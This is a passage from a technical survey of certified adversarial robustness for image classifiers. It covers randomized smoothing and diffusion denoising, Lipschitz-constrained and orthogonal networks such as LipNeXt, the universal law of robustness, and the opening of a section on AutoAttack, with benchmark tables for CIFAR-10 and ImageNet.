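Salman and colleagues proved the theorem in another way that connects it to the Lipschitz certificate. When any function with values between 0 and 1 is smoothed, Φ⁻¹ of the result has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A perturbation of length r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ, so the two cannot meet before r reaches R. This constant depends only on the noise, so there is no need to multiply bounds for dozens of layers.

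The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 97, far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Their ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%.

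### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often the candidate wins.
3. Compute a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, certify a radius of σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

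The last step sets pB to 1 − pA, its largest possible value. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this certifies nothing when pA is below one half, even when the full formula gives a positive radius. For example, if "cat" gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. The difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes.

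Sampling also limits the certified radius of even the easiest images. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, no image can get a certified radius larger than 3.8σ. Raising that maximum to 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images in the validation set would take over 1,500 hours, which *RRISE* (2026) gives as its reason for estimating the radius with a surrogate model instead. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving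 an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote is nearly tied.

A higher σ raises the maximum radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for networks trained on noisy pictures in the usual way, from the comparison in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

| Noise σ | Maximum radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
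|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 12.2% |

Researchers usually report the best σ for each radius, so the figures for a method at different radii often come from different networks.

### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% without changing the theorem. They trained the base classifier on adversarial examples chosen to fool the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier itself.

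Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers by averaging the correct class's probability over noisy copies of the input before taking the logarithm. The more obvious attack, which maximises the average loss over the copies, works badly because the loss on a single copy can be enormous. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. One perturbation leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on the two copies, and another leaves it with 0.4 on both. The second is more damaging because the correct class loses both votes instead of one. But the average loss is 3.5 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the obvious attack selects the first. Salman and colleagues' loss is 0.80 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so their attack selects the second.

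In training, they attacked each image with a gradient method such as PGD, estimating the network's average prediction from one to eight noisy copies. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the attacked image. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates than this method. On ImageNet, the new method lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points at σ = 0.25 and raised certified accuracy at radius 3.5 from 9% to 17%. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%.

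### Removing the noise first

Training a network to recognise noisy pictures lowers its accuracy. In 2020 a group led by Salman proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. With the denoisers of the time, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at radius 0.5.

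Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and learn to do so by restoring pictures that someone has deliberately made noisy. In training, a picture x becomes

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. Smoothing instead adds noise of size σ to the full-strength picture. If the smoothed picture is multiplied by √α, the two forms match when σ² = (1 − α)/α. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. The method therefore scales the noisy picture, runs the diffusion model once at the matching noise level and passes the result to the classifier.

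Carlini and colleagues used a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a public classifier with 305 million, without training anything themselves. They reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result. Their clean accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 67% for Cohen and colleagues.

Running the diffusion model once worked better than its usual step-by-step process. Each ordinary step adds some new noise, and the model then fills in details that were not in the original picture. A single pass gives a blurry but more faithful image. Training the model on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images cleaned by a normally trained diffusion model, but only 60.1% when the diffusion model was trained at that noise level alone.

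Some of the improvement came from better classifiers and more training data. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier pre-trained on a large outside collection reached 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on CIFAR-10. But the second classifier reached 63.8% after brief further training on denoised CIFAR-10 images, so outside data was not essential in this case.

At large radii the method did worse than its predecessors. At radius 3.0 it certified 13.1% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original picture when the noise is very strong. Their smaller samples probably contributed too. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues. At σ = 1.0, a certificate of radius 3.0 allows at most three wrong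 answers in 10,000 copies, but about 100 in 100,000.

### Denoising since 2023

*DiffSmooth* (2023) added a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues instead changed how the classifier was trained. The denoised image equals the clean one plus a multiple of the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. They adjusted the random noise by a gradient step so that this error would make the classifier more likely to err, then trained the classifier on the result.

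On ImageNet at radius 0.5, this gave a certified accuracy of 74%. With the same classifier, Carlini and colleagues' method gave 62%, or 68% after ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so the 95% margin of error on their 74% is about nine points. The 71.1% from 2022 used a different, larger classifier, but it was measured on 1,000 images and is better supported. The 2025 result may not be an improvement on it.

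| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues (2018) | 33% | 16% | not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 67% | 49% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues (2019) | 65% | 56% | 20% |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 60% | 33% | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 79% | 74% | 29% |

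The first five rows follow Carlini and colleagues' comparison, and clean accuracy is that of the network used at radius 0.5.

Other methods, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), vary the noise between images, so an image that is easy to recognise could get more noise and a larger radius. The proof above compares two noise distributions with the same σ, so it fails if an attacker's change to the image also changes σ. Sun and colleagues note that several early attempts broke the guarantee in this way, though later ones are sound.

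*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reported much larger gains against ℓ1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 86.1% at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The method certifies almost ten times faster because it calculates the noise's effect on a linear approximation of the network. This certifies the real network only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error; otherwise the figures are estimates, like CLEVER's.

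Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use no noise and report certified accuracy on ImageNet that is competitive with or better than that of the best methods. A pre-trained network turns each picture into a list of features, and the classifier picks the class whose features form the nearest ellipsoid. A formula gives the certified radius in feature space. To convert it to pixels, they need the local Lipschitz constant of the pre-trained network, which is very hard to bound for large networks.

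### The limits of smoothing in high dimensions

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers ℓ2 perturbations, and its radius must be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius, where d is the number of values in the image. An ℓ∞ certificate of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples requires a σ of at least 1.6. In the table of noise levels above, accuracy had already fallen to 43.6% at σ = 1.0.

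On CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller, the better method depends on the ℓ∞ radius. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues' converted certificates are still slightly better than the best interval-based result of 2026. At 8/255, interval-based training is well ahead. The conversion then needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 the best smoothed network in Sun and colleagues' comparison has a certified accuracy of only 23.1%.

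In 2020, three groups, led by Kumar, Yang and Blum, proved versions of the same limit for broad families of noise distributions. The ℓ∞ radius that vote shares can certify shrinks as 1/√d unless the noise on each pixel grows as √d. These results apply to proofs based only on how often each class wins under one noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) therefore samples from a second distribution to get more information about the base classifier.

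How much the limit matters depends on how much noise large pictures can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue that they can tolerate more than small ones. A classifier that averages each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gets a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so it can handle four times as much noise as it could on a picture that was 56 × 56 to begin with. The ℓ2 length of a given ℓ∞ change is also four times larger, so enlarging a picture need not reduce its ℓ∞ radius. But this argument does not help at a fixed size, where a radius of 4/255 still needs σ = 1.6.

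Strong noise can also stop the smoothed classifier from predicting a class at all. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studied classes whose inputs fill only a limited region. For example, such a class might fill a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of almost exactly 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9, so almost every noisy copy of the ball's centre lands outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier doesn't predict the class even at the centre. At σ = 0.17 the copies stay inside, but the maximum certified radius is 0.65, even though the nearest point outside the ball is 10 away.

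### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean radius over the test images, counting an image as zero if the classifier gets it wrong or abstains. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from leading conferences and found ten that adapted the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven relied on this average and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

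The average certified radius can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose there are two test images, σ = 1 and no sampling error. One classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of the first image and 60% of those of the second, which gives radii of 1.28 and 0.25 and an average of 0.77. A second classifier is right on 99.9% of the copies of the first image but only 40% of those of the second. It gets the second image wrong, so that image counts as zero, but the radius of the first rises to 3.09 and the average doubles to 1.55.

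This happens because Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. Raising the vote share of an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the average as raising that of another image from 0% to 76%, while raising a vote share from 0% to 49% adds nothing.

The ranking can also depend on the number of samples. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is wrong on half the images. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. At σ = 1 their average radii are:

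| Samples per image | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 samples, the constant classifier always wins. With 100,000 its average is 1.9, and the other's is below 1.3.

To test whether this bias had affected research, Sun and colleagues trained networks to do well only on easy images. They dropped hard images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 this gave a higher average radius than any published method they compared. At σ = 1.0 the average was 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method and 0.534 for plain training on noisy images. But accuracy at radius 0 was only 42.0%, while plain training reached 51.5%. The published methods were also more accurate than plain training at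 large radii and usually less accurate at small ones.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found a similar effect with diffusion models. Denoising each noisy copy several times and taking a vote lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy, because it made the answers on easy images more consistent.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has progressed, since certified accuracy at large radii has risen. The ImageNet results at radius 0.5 do not depend on the average certified radius. For comparisons with a fixed number of samples, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius with the best σ for that radius, as Carlini and colleagues did. When the number of samples varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares. A classifier that has more images than another above every vote share from 50% to 100% is better at any radius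 and with any number of samples.

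## Networks with a Lipschitz constant of one, 2017 to 2026

The certified radius described earlier, the margin divided by √2 · L, is too small to be useful for ordinary networks such as AlexNet, because multiplying the bounds on their layers gives a very large L. From 2017, researchers began to change the networks instead of looking for better bounds. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the product of the layers' constants is at most one at any depth, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, without the sampling that randomised smoothing needs.

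In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of one has a margin of only 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

### Penalties and margins

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed each weight matrix W towards being orthogonal, which means that WᵀW is the identity matrix I. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects it without changing its length, so all the matrix's singular values are one. After each training step they applied the update

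W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which changes a singular value s to s + β(s − s³). Values below one rise and values slightly above one fall. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one update and 0.995 after two. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, which kept the values near one without guaranteeing it.

Parseval training raised accuracy under a moderate FGSM attack from 76.62% to 81.76%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. "Parseval Networks" reports no tests against stronger attacks and no certificates. Tsuzuku and colleagues later ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on residual networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, a Parseval network kept 17.92% accuracy and an ordinary one 20.98%. Tsuzuku and colleagues point to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by learned factors and can therefore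 cancel any limit on the weight matrices.

Their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, includes those factors in L. During training it adds √2 · c · L to the score of every class except the correct one, where c is the desired radius. The correct class then scores highest only if its original lead is large enough to certify radius c. On SVHN, the trained network kept 55.11% accuracy under the same attack, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower. The median certified radius was still only 0.029. On the small MNIST network described earlier, the training reduced the slack in the estimate of L from a factor of about 40 to 1.42.

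### Why ReLU layers waste the bound

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that multiplying layer constants, rather than any weakness in the Lipschitz constant itself, prevents networks from getting stronger certificates. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and withstands every perturbation smaller than c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the ℓ2 norm, which would allow a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual 36/255.

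Huster and colleagues acknowledged that such a function might do badly on new images. But the networks they trained with a penalty on the product bound were underfitting. Their certificates were much weaker even on the training images, and extra layers helped little.

Their simplest example is the absolute value, which a ReLU network computes as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

A network with two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, whose slope is never steeper than one. The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which multiplies distances by √2, and the last layer adds the two neurons' outputs, which can multiply distances by √2 again. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore gives a bound of 2, which is too high because one of the two neurons is always off.

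For the ℓ∞ norm, Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product bound below 2. Their proof adds up the sizes of the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the steepness at both ends. This total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|, and at most 2k for a network with product bound k. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 22, so it needs a product bound of at least 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is one.

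### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, used gradients to explain why ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of one can compute only a limited range of functions. If every layer has a constant of at most one, the gradient can shrink but never grow as it passes back through the network. The network can therefore have a gradient of length one everywhere only if every layer preserves the gradient's length, a property called gradient-norm preservation. A ReLU that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero. Anil and colleagues proved that if a ReLU network's weight matrices have an ℓ2 operator norm of at most one and its gradient has length one almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function, so these networks cannot compute |x|.

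Their replacement, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting changes only the order of the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| without any layer stretching distances:

1. Turn x into (x, −x)/√2.
2. Put the larger value first, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. Subtract the second value from the first and divide by √2, which gives |x|.

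With ReLUs in step 2, the values are max(0, x)/√2 and max(0, −x)/√2. Adding them and dividing by √2 gives only |x|/2.

The difference also appeared in trained networks. When Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, the ReLU network reached only about 8. In the ReLU networks with the tightest limits, about 10% of the neurons were always on and so acted linearly. In a test with cone-shaped functions of 512 inputs, where a perfect network scores 1, seven-layer networks scored 0.49 with ReLUs, 0.88 with sorting in pairs and 1.00 with sorting across whole layers.

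Changing the activation does not make the product bound exact if the weights are unrestricted. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computed true Lipschitz constants for unrestricted networks that had learned |x|. The product bound was too high by almost 200% on average with ReLUs and by 60% with sorting activations.

### Orthogonal layers

The weight matrices must preserve the gradient as well. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of one, but the resulting matrix can still shrink some directions greatly. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, the normalised matrix stretches them by 1 and 0.25. Ten such layers can shrink a difference between two images about a millionfold.

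An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction by a factor of exactly one. The product bound, which is usually loose, therefore equals the true Lipschitz constant for a stack of square orthogonal matrices and sorting steps.

An ordinary gradient step makes a matrix lose its orthogonality. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate the weights from it. Brau and colleagues give the formulas, two of which use the matrix A = θ − θᵀ:

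- **Cayley layers** (2021) use W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal for every θ.
- **SOC**, or skew orthogonal convolutions (2021), use the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and stop after a limited number of terms. The full series is exactly orthogonal.
- **AOL**, or almost-orthogonal layers (2022), divide column i of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The result never has a constant above one, and it is orthogonal if the columns of θ are perpendicular.
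- **SLL** (2023) computes x − 2θD⁻¹ max(0, θᵀx + b), where D is a diagonal matrix containing the same row sums as in AOL.

If A is a 2 × 2 matrix, it has zeros on its diagonal, and its other two entries are a and −a. The exponential then gives a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley formula gives a rotation by 2 · arctan(a). With a = 1, the angles are 57° and 90°.

ReLUs can work if the layer also passes its input on, as SLL does. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, SLL computes x − 2 · max(0, x), which equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of one. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of one can approximate any single-output function with that constant.

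Convolutions apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and are harder to make orthogonal. Cayley networks use the Fourier transform to turn a convolution into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, then apply the formula to each matrix. SOC sums its series by applying a convolution repeatedly, and must do so again for every image. AOL only rescales the convolution's weights. It does this at every step of training, but a finished network can store the rescaled weights and run as fast as an ordinary one. Hu and colleagues note that AOL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

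### Training for larger margins

A network with a constant of one can still have margins close to zero. GloRo (2021) added a class that means "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. Suppose L = 1, "cat" scores 2.0 and "dog" scores 1.5. At ε = 36/255 the extra class scores 1.70, so "cat" wins and is certified. At ε = 108/255 the extra class scores 2.10 and wins, so the image is not certified. Training with the usual classification loss on all the scores, including the extra one, therefore optimises certified accuracy directly.

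GloRo works without orthogonal layers by estimating each layer's Lipschitz constant with power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector until the vector points in the direction the layer stretches most. LiResNet (2023) used the same approach in deeper residual networks and penalised the product of the constants. Its loss function, EMMA, requires the full margin only over the highest-scoring incorrect class for each image, instead of over every incorrect class.

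BRONet (2025) returned to exact orthogonality with the formula

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of θ's columns and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged. It is a reflection, so it preserves lengths. BRONet's loss also puts less weight on images whose margins already exceed the target, so training concentrates on the others.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has no unrestricted matrix θ. Its optimiser moves the weight matrix W along the orthogonal manifold, the set of all orthogonal matrices:

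1. Compute the ordinary gradient for W.
2. Remove the part of it that would change lengths. The rest describes a small rotation.
3. Multiply W by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix that represents this rotation.

Because training steps are small, a few terms of the series for exp(Δ) are usually enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in two dimensions, I + Δ + Δ²/2 changes lengths by about one part in 800 million. These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data Hu and colleagues replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. At regular intervals they also return to an earlier W and apply half of the rotation accumulated since then, which stabilises training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by nearly one percentage point.

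The optimiser handles square matrices but not convolutions, so LipNeXt needed another way to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Averaging neighbours, for instance, turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros. A convolution that meets the condition shifts the image and may reverse the sign of its values.

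Each LipNeXt block uses shifts, which have no weights to learn. The block adds a learned pattern that marks each position, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, and shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions. It then reverses the mixing, applies a second orthogonal matrix, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 73.2% with this design, 53.6% without shifts and 67.4% when all channels were shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about where things were in the image.

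### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives figures that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
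| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2023) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

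Without extra data, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. Its developers trained it with a loss that can require larger margins. Brau and colleagues note that stronger settings of this loss raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy, so AOL's lead may come more from its training than from its layers.

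The larger LipNeXt was better at 36/255 but worse at both larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, which they corrected by adding images from a diffusion model to the training set. This raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the network's size added 2.5 points more. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so steady gains need exponentially more data.

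The choice of orthogonal layer now seems to matter less than the rest of the design. BRONet's developers compared seven kinds of layer in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated images. At 36/255, the results ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers reached 77.7%, up from 61.4% in the original 2021 network.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet had been the main weakness of these networks. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, LiResNet had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters raised certified accuracy to 22.4% and clean accuracy to 41.0%, so clean accuracy improved more. At a radius of 36/255, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size had a certified accuracy of 41.2%, just above the 40.7% of a BRONet with 86 million parameters that was trained with generated images.

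LipNeXt could grow this large partly because its operations work in 16-bit arithmetic. On eight H100 processors, a one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through the training data. The much smaller BRONet took 10.5 minutes, because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network four times deeper, from 32 blocks to 128, raised that accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

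Randomised smoothing still certifies more at radius 1. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, a network trained in the usual way on noisy images reached 37.2%.

### Versions for the ℓ∞ norm

The same idea works in the ℓ∞ norm, where the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix in this norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Keeping this sum at one makes neurons insensitive. For example, if a neuron spreads its weight evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, changing one of them by 1 moves the neuron's output by 1/3,072.

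ℓ∞-distance nets (2021) replace the weighted sum with a distance. Each neuron stores a list of numbers w and computes

maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If no input changes by more than ε, no difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by more than ε, and neither does the largest one. The neuron therefore has a Lipschitz constant of one for any w, so w needs no constraint during training. A change in a single input can also change the output by the same amount.

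SortNet (2022) generalises the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Each neuron sorts the absolute differences between its inputs and its learned parameters by size, then takes a weighted sum of them, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting two lists cannot increase the largest gap between corresponding entries, so the Lipschitz constant is still at most one. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT, an interval-trained ReLU network from 2026.

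### How many parameters a smooth network needs

Larger networks have generally had higher certified accuracy, and a theorem suggests one reason. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters trained on n examples of d numbers each. They proved that if the model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

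√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits. With about n parameters a model can fit the labels, but its constant must then be around √d. A constant that does not grow with d requires about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof is a counting argument. With constants left out, it runs as follows for random labels of 1 and −1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. In many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, its value is close to its average at almost every point. This property is called isoperimetry.
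2. The function can therefore be near 1 or near −1 often, but not both. The probability that it fits all n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions.
4. The chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

The result is nearly the best possible, because if the training points are well separated, placing a smooth bump at each one fits any labels with a small Lipschitz constant and takes only n(d + 1) parameters.

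Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks, and called the comparison highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they replaced d, the number of pixels, with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a requirement of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. The networks had become robust at between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters. By the same reasoning, robust ImageNet models would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at least five times as many as the largest LipNeXt has.

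The law implies that small networks with a Lipschitz constant fixed at one must underfit noisy data. This is consistent with the underfitting that Huster and colleagues saw, though the restrictions of ReLU layers also explain it. The law does not imply that large networks are robust, and ordinary networks with billions of parameters are not. It applies only to training data, so it could not have been used to predict that a larger LipNeXt would certify fewer CIFAR-10 test images at 108/255, or that generated images would reverse this. The law also requires noisy labels, since a small, smooth model may fit labels that follow a simple rule.

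The theorem also does not set a useful numerical minimum for the Lipschitz constant. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes the original bound with its constants, including a division by 2⁹. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Even with the noise and isoperimetry constants set to 1 and the logarithm left out, the bound exceeds one only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. The forecast for ImageNet ignores these constants and relies on how the bound scales.

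Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the weights, and showed that the law fails for three-layer networks without such a limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about nd parameters for classifiers, whereas the original theorem concerns numerical predictions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data distribution, but its general bound is much weaker. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), that bound grows only as n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

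## Stronger attacks and better adversarial training, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training with PGD held up in the 2018 tests, and new attacks since then have lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only about three percentage points. Most other unproven defences have failed. Newer adversarially trained networks have raised accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 from 44% to about 75%.

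### AutoAttack

By 2020 most researchers tested their defences with PGD, and their results often overstated robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this partly to PGD's fixed step size, which usually makes the attack stop improving after a few steps. The usual training loss also weakened the attack, because large scores mask its gradient, as they had with defensive distillation.

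Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

Croce and Hein also designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image of class y, it is

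−(score of y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. The new loss strengthened the attack more than the new step sizes did. Over 43 networks, average accuracy under PGD was 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD, which uses the new step sizes, lowered it to 48.53% with DLR.

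AutoAttack combines four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

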